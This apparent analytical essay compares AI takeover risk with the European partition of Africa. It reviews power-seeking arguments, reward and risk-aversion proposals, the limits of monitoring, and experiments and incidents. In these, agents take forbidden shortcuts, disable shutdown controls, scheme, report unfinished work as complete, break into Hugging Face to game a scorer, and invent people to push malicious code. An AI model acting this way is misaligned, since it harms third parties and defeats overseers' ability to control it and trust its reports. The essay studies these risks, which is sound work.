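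Two sides with different values can sometimes both gain from a compromise. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a dispute between people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals and deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake. If each side has an even chance of total victory, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting is worth 50 to each on average. A compromise might give each side 60 for certain, because some ways of reducing suffering hardly affect what the ecologists care about. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be harder to accommodate. People could not use the metal it made into paperclips, so the only gain from compromise would be avoiding the losses of a fight.

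Another reply is that an AI could take power without breaking the law or using violence. One commenter imagined AI systems spreading an ideology so compelling that people would accept starvation so that a robot economy could keep growing. The commenter also imagined AI systems bribing politicians to legalise heat pollution, then building robot factories across the ocean floor until the oceans boiled. Barnett said he would count the second scenario as violent and unlawful, unless bribery was legal and nobody tried to stop the AI systems. The commenter replied that the AI systems could lobby legally instead. Barnett accepts that his argument does not cover a peaceful process in which people voluntarily hand over control. If an AI takeover means AI systems seizing control by their own action, whether such a handover would count depends on how far they had brought it about.

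Barnett also notes that most people on Earth do not fully share his values and could easily overpower him, but have not done so. He argues that if powerful agents with different values always tried to take over, there would have been many more violent takeovers. This is a fair objection to the claim that such agents always try, but laws protect him, and the people around him are roughly as capable as he is. The partition of Africa is less reassuring. Europeans traded on Africa's coasts for four centuries without conquering most of the continent, then conquered nearly all of it in about thirty years.

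### What power-seeking theorems fail to show

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. They start from Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, that certain things, such as resources, help with almost any goal, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, breaks this reasoning into three claims:

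1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the second does not follow from it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the terms used above, his chance of success would be 1, but T − I would be less than B. The third claim is much stronger still, since very few of the many people who want a salary also want to rule the world.

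One model that Thorstad examines, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. A superintelligent agent moves resources between them to maximise the total value it places on all the regions. It will drain a region it doesn't care about whenever the resources are worth more to it elsewhere, which is bad for any people living there. But this result depends on assuming that the agent doesn't care what happens in that region, and the dispute is about whether real AI systems would be so indifferent.

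Alexander Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume an agent maximises some reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, and show that one can rearrange any desirable reward function into many undesirable ones. The result takes little account of the designers, and Thorstad replies that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. Carlsmith makes the same point with an analogy he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to expect a factory-built car to fail.

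Thorstad also finds that several theorems prove something weaker than a drive for power, such as a tendency to keep options open or avoid shutdown. Some of the threats they describe may have simple technical fixes. The theorems also often involve agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to moral reasons. He cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

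That last point is only a partial answer, as Thorstad recognises, because an agent may understand that an act is wrong without caring. His criticisms show that the theorems do not prove the third claim, but the claim could still be true. A developer who fails to give an AI the intended values could produce one that cares too little about people. Judging how likely this is would require evidence about how training works in practice.

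### Giving AI systems a reason to cooperate

If an AI's choice to seek power depends on its best peaceful alternative, people can make that alternative better. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* distinguishes this from blocking routes to power. He suggests rewards that would be useful for many goals, such as limited control over a secure set of computers or a say in what happens to future copies of the system. Humans could also promise to work out what an AI wanted once they have better tools for studying it, and to reward it then.

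To discourage an AI from seizing power, a reward has to improve the peaceful option more than it improves takeover. This may be easier than it sounds, because even legal protections for every AI, including uncooperative ones, would be worth more to a system that left the legal order in place. Other rewards could be given only for actions people can verify, such as reporting another AI's misconduct with evidence.

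An AI also has to believe an offer of payment. Developers test AI systems by giving them false information and staging opportunities for bad behaviour, so an AI that knows about these tests may suspect that the offer is another test. Carlsmith recommends setting aside a communication channel that people never use for deception. He is wary of trying to deter AI systems with punishment, on moral and practical grounds.

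*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI that values every extra unit of resources equally and has an even chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer this AI more than half of the universe to keep it from rebelling. The paper therefore proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last.

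Its main example is an AI whose satisfaction from wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and humans have a 51 percent chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Rebellion is then worth about 0.5 to the AI. A promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Spread over time at an annual rate of 10 percent, that is roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with one ten-thousandth of this risk aversion would need about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which people might be able to afford for very valuable work.

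The method stops working when the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. With a 60 percent chance of successful rebellion and a 51 percent chance of payment, even an infinite payment would be worth only 0.51 to it. The paper accepts that extremely powerful systems may be in this position and focuses on earlier systems, which could help with research on making later ones safe. Carlsmith is likewise most hopeful about rewarding weaker systems.

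Training an AI to be risk-averse is an awkward safeguard against failing to train it to have the right goals, since both attempts could fail for the same reason. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that risk aversion is an easier target than the right goals, because trainers can reward it accurately and many different degrees of it would work. But an AI that is too risk-averse might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger but less certain payment.

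### What the partition suggests about peaceful alternatives

Barnett's peaceful route, in which an AI would get what it wanted through contracts and lawful influence without governing anybody, resembles the informal control that British merchants relied on for much of the nineteenth century. Gallagher and Robinson argued that Britain turned to annexation when such arrangements stopped working. The comparison is an inference from history, which cannot show what AI systems would do, but if they are similar, the failure of their peaceful route could matter as much as takeover becoming easier.

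In the basic case, an AI with a 50 percent chance of success does not attempt takeover, because the threshold is 73 percent. If a new law then prevents AI systems from holding property, and the value of the peaceful alternative falls from 60 to 20, the threshold drops to 47 percent. The AI now makes the attempt, even though takeover is no easier and the AI wants it no more than before. The risk of a rival AI seizing power first could have the same effect, as the threat of French or German tariffs did in Africa.

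The Asante case suggests why credibility might matter so much. Britain exiled King Prempeh even though he had offered to submit and pay, arguing that his promise was unreliable. An AI might reason the same way about human promises, especially if people had made it false offers during tests.

Informal control also harmed the people subject to it. In Egypt, European control of the finances helped provoke the revolt that led to the British occupation. *Risk-Averse AIs* raises a similar worry that very large payments to an AI could leave it better placed to seize the rest. Peaceful trade may therefore be a stable alternative to takeover or a step towards it, depending on how much power the trade transfers.

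### Where the comparison fails

Developers shape an AI's goals through training and can keep changing them until the system is too capable to control, whereas Africans did not choose what European governments wanted. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it makes the partition of Africa a poor basis for estimating how often AI systems would seek power. A company that discovered a strong wish for control in its system could try to train that wish away, but it might only teach the system to hide it. The company's influence over the system's goals is less useful if it cannot tell which has happened.

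An AI system that has never sought power may also have no goal that power would serve. King Leopold II was trying to acquire a colony decades before he got one, so there is independent evidence that he wanted it. Inferring that an AI system has a hidden wish for power because takeover would be useful repeats the mistake of inferring Britain's wish for northern Nigeria from the conquest, with even less evidence, because no conquest has taken place. The system could still develop a new goal later, through further training or in a situation that training did not cover, but that would not be a case of easier access to power letting it act on a long-held aim.

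Humans can alter an AI's options as well as its goals. African rulers could also limit Europeans' options, as Menelik did by buying modern rifles, but they could not constantly supervise European armies. Developers can restrict what an AI has access to, monitor its work and test how it responds to apparent opportunities. These measures have limits. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI needs only five bad actions to escape, and people check one action in every thousand. The chance that nobody checks any of the five is 99.5 percent. Carlsmith also thinks that a superintelligent system could find strategies that humans would not recognise.

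The two kinds of control can work against each other. An AI that expects its developers to replace its goals has less to gain from waiting, because it may later stop pursuing what it wants now. The developers' power to retrain it could then make remaining peaceful less attractive and give it a reason to seek power while its chance of success was still modest. This would not apply to an AI that cared only about short tasks or did not object to people changing its goals.

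## Experiments and incidents in which AI systems had an opportunity

Researchers can put the same AI system in the same position hundreds of times and change one condition at a time. Historians have nothing comparable. For example, British governments decided what to do about Asante several times in thirty years, but both the ministers and the kingdom changed between decisions.

An experiment of this kind has to separate ability from propensity, meaning how often a system takes an action when it is able to. A system that never breaks into a computer may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. The ideal experiment would keep the model the same, avoid telling it to misbehave, and vary how easy misbehaviour is, how much the model gains from it and how likely people are to notice. If the model has stable goals and is held back only by the difficulty and the risk of being noticed, it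 should misbehave more often as these fall.

### Ten models under eight conditions

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to this design. It tested ten models on seven office tasks in simulated computer systems. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The official procedure was to cut back the team's services and ask for an extension, but the agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) could also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to submit a job under somebody else's account or to disable the controls that would shut down the agent's machine. The prompts did not point out the shortcuts. A program checked the computer's state afterwards to see whether the agent had used one.

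Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 210 runs per condition and 1,680 in all. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Most of the counts below are calculated from the percentage-point differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report, and the count for monitored runs is the total minus the other counts.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
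|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect. It made that route worse without making the shortcut easier, as when a government annexes a territory because informal control has stopped working. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of such research, describes a similar result in chess, where agents tampered with the board more often after researchers told them that they could not win by normal play. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn, however, that the effect depends on how their tasks blocked the route and on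 whether an agent could get around the block.

Loosening the rules is the closest parallel here to conquest becoming cheaper. Agents took the shortcut 4 times at baseline, 14 times when the rules were vague and 17 times when the rules allowed it. But taking a permitted shortcut is not disobedience, and an agent that misread a vague rule may not have meant to disobey.

The permitted shortcuts are a better test for a latent motive. An agent with a standing wish for credits or access should take them whenever it is allowed to, even if they don't help with its task. When the permitted shortcut was useless for the task, agents took it in only 1 run in 210. This suggests that these agents took shortcuts to finish their work, though the possible gains were too small to rule out a wish for something larger.

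The monitoring result is less informative. The difference between six cases and four could easily be due to chance, and a rate that starts at 2 percent can't fall much. The experiment would have better tested whether the risk of detection restrains agents if it had monitored those whose official route was blocked.

Models that faced the same options differed greatly in propensity. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. In one pair of runs, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 both cut back services and asked for an extension, but were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. It had the same transfer tool as GLM-5.1, so inability probably doesn't explain the difference, though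 GPT-5.5 might also have taken the credits if the gain had been larger.

A review of the transcripts, done mostly by other AI models, confirmed a real shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. The agent had tried the official route first in 74 of those 83. The researchers found no evidence of coherent planning against the user.

A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, with the official route blocked again. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could report the obstacle and have that count as finishing the task, they took the shortcut in 4 of 18. This option improved the peaceful alternative, much as Carlsmith's proposed rewards would. But a general reminder to report obstacles also reduced shortcuts to 4 of 18, as did stating the particular rule in the prompt. The improved alternative may therefore have worked mainly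 as another reminder.

### Threats, goals and the chance of being caught

Self-preservation is one of the motives people most often expect in AI systems, so several experiments threaten the agent. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer for 2,800 tasks. In half the tasks, they threatened to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. Independently of the threat, they varied whether they told the agent that people would review its work for shortcuts. They defined power-seeking as any attempt to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required.

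| Condition | Tasks with apparent power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Neither threat nor notice | 2.00% |
| Threat only | 1.00% |
| Notice only | 2.14% |
| Both | 2.14% |

An AI judge produced these rates. With 700 tasks per condition, the lowest rate represents 7 tasks and the highest 15, too few to show that either the threat or the notice had an effect. Human reviewers later rejected 11 of the judge's 51 positive findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.56 percent, partly because it kept starting later tasks without instructions. Azarm and colleagues attributed this more to confusion than to ambition.

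Task length mattered more. Agents sought power in 8.7 percent of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of tasks they finished within five. Longer tasks give agents more chances to misbehave, which must explain part of the increase. A long task may also be a sign that the usual way of doing it is failing.

The experiment also shows how easily an observer could infer the wrong motive. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of security alerts telling it to abandon its work. Its stated reason was that an outsider had forged the messages, though the rejections alone look like resistance to human control. When threatened with termination, it often went back to repair tasks it had failed, and openly said it was trying to get above 70 percent.

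In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the motive directly. They tested five older models in 400 scenarios for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with the assigned task. With no added goal or pressure, the scheming rate was 22 to 32 percent. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would end the agent's contract, added 2 to 8 percentage points. But when the prompt gave the agent a long-term goal, such as staying deployed, the rate rose to 74 to 81 percent in four of the models.

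The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during trials, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models scheme in ordinary use. Their AI judge also overcounted scheming. In a sample that people checked, about one in six of the cases it had labelled as scheming was not. The effect of adding a goal is much too large for either problem to explain. Because the researchers supplied that goal, the experiment shows that these models will often act covertly on a goal that someone gives them, but not whether they already have such goals.

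*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment, raises the same difficulty. Researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well until a cue appeared, and then to behave harmfully. The experiment shows that a behaviour can lie dormant, though people sometimes cite it as proof that an AI system can hide a motive. The cue triggered the harmful behaviour but didn't make it any easier to carry out.

Monitoring mostly did not reduce scheming in Ruan and colleagues' experiment, though it should have if the risk of detection deters AI systems. Telling agents that someone was monitoring their actions, but not their reasoning, raised the scheming rate by about five percentage points in three models. In OpenAI's o1, for example, it rose from 71 to 76 percent. Telling agents that both were monitored had little effect. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led the models to think about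 evasion. The agents also already had a goal and a hint about how to pursue it, and may have treated the warning as another part of the puzzle.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) varies the true risk of being caught more finely, using eleven levels from 0 to 100 percent, with ten trials of each type of agent at each level. The prompt also sets what the agent believes about that risk. It instructs one type, for instance, to put the risk above 90 percent, which should deter that agent even when the true risk is zero. Such an experiment can separate the perceived risk from the actual risk, which historians of the partition can seldom do. But an agent that follows instructions to be cautious may only be playing a role, so its caution is weak evidence of its own propensity.

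### Rewards for lying

Lying is easier to study than the pursuit of power, because every conversation offers a chance to do it. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with an incentive to deceive did so 51 percent of the time (plus or minus about seven points). Training it towards honesty reduced this to 40 percent. *DecepEval* (October 2026) found that agents deceived more with such incentives than without them on all three kinds of task it tested. In one case, an agent that knew it had not finished revoking passwords reported the job as complete.

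In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a strategy game announced their next moves, and 44 percent of the announcements were false even when the rules did not permit lying, compared with 65 percent when they did. Almost all of the increase came from agents that announced one target and attacked another.

These results support the simple idea that a fixed model misbehaves more when misbehaviour has greater benefits or smaller drawbacks. They don't show that the models were pursuing a settled aim. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that most models broke promises in games without showing any awareness of it in their written reasoning. They took the higher immediate payoff, which requires much less planning than waiting for a chance to seize power.

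*PropensityBench* (2025) raises a further doubt about whether the models have stable aims. It measures how often agents choose a tool they should not use. Changing the tools' names raised this rate from 15.8 to 59.3 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, although the action had become no easier and no more rewarding. If wording alone can nearly quadruple the rate, a change in behaviour when an action becomes easier is poor evidence that the model already had a fixed preference for it.

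### Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra

A more capable model can do more with the same opportunity, so comparing successive models might show whether such actions are becoming easier. In September 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

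How often a model completes an attack depends on how often it tries and how often its attempts succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that Astra completes an attack in 30 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in 6 percent. The difference could come entirely from ability, if both try in 30 percent of runs but Sol succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts and Astra in all of them. It could also come entirely from propensity, if both succeed in half their attempts but Sol tries in 12 percent of runs and Astra in 60 percent.

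Even if a count showed that Astra attempts attacks more often, the reason could be that it can tell it would succeed, which is the cost-lowering explanation, or that its training gave it different goals. To narrow this down, researchers could first order each model to carry out the attack, to measure its ability, and then observe what it does without orders on the targets it is able to attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a contrary result. The company gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards. Astra, the more capable model, never did, so inability is unlikely to be the reason.

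The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI trained Astra against this particular kind of misbehaviour without changing the underlying problem. It points out that in realistic work settings Astra misbehaved only two to three times less often than Sol. The post says this is hard to explain otherwise, which seems too strong, since Astra might also have recognised the test. But the argument fits AISI's finding that Astra attacked more often than earlier models in a different situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now clarifies how the test relates to training and warns that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

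### Whether the agents knew it was a test

A model that recognises a test may expect people to examine everything it does. Its good behaviour is then evidence of how it acts when detection is almost certain, but much weaker evidence of how it would act unobserved. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their 1,680 transcripts for signs that the agent suspected a test and found 11 clear cases. In ten of them the agent did not take the shortcut, and one Gemini agent reasoned that breaking the rules would mean failing "an alignment test". In the remaining case the agent took the shortcut anyway.

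Eleven cases are too few to have affected the main result, but the search could find only suspicions that a model had expressed. A test can also overstate harmful propensities as well as hide them, because an agent that thinks it is in a game may do things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined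 the attack.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, which the test's makers had included by mistake. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked. OpenAI had earlier said that the agents wanted to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On either account, the motive came from the task, and the agents had no honest way to complete it, as in the condition that produced the most shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*.

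In one respect, the timing fits the explanation that long-held aims lead to action when they become easier to pursue. The agents had been trying to fool the scorer for more than two days. Their aim stayed the same, but once one of them shared a way into Hugging Face, they had an easier way to pursue it. Hundreds dropped other projects and joined in. Of 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours, over 90 percent took part.

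But the agents' aim was a passing score, which they had pursued openly all along. Control of Hugging Face's computers was a means to that end, as ruling a territory was for a British minister who wanted secure trade. METR attributes the later drop in activity partly to the end of many agents' runs and partly to how little the intrusion had told them about the scorer. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had less reason to lose interest.

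This is less reassuring than it may sound, because instrumental convergence requires only a goal that power would serve, and passing a test was such a goal. That goal was also short-lived, which limits how much power would have been worth acquiring.

The wish to pass their own tests explains only part of the agents' behaviour. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to give the others information. Such help can make an action easier for a whole group, and METR thinks the agents reached some results that none could have reached alone.

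The agents were also mistaken about their alternatives. Early on, the group had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the problems. The agents held back from submitting these because they believed the scorer would check how they got the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Like the officials Koponen describes, they acted on what they expected.

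METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents also influenced one another throughout, so the 90 percent figure cannot be used to estimate what an agent working alone would do.

### AISI's 122 runs

Later that month, AISI had agents attack a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the most the agents could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

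| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 21 percent of its runs and Sol in 3 percent, but the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind. According to OpenAI, even Sol's one such run used something that another company's agent had left in public view. Each agent's activity could make misbehaviour easier for the next, as French conquests in West Africa supplied soldiers for later ones.

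AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with the correct instructions did the same thing. Nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which may also have contributed.

AISI had allowed earlier models open internet access and considered the risk acceptable. It says it had not seen the new behaviour before. The earlier models may have lacked the skill to attempt anything similar, or their training may have made them less inclined to try. AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.
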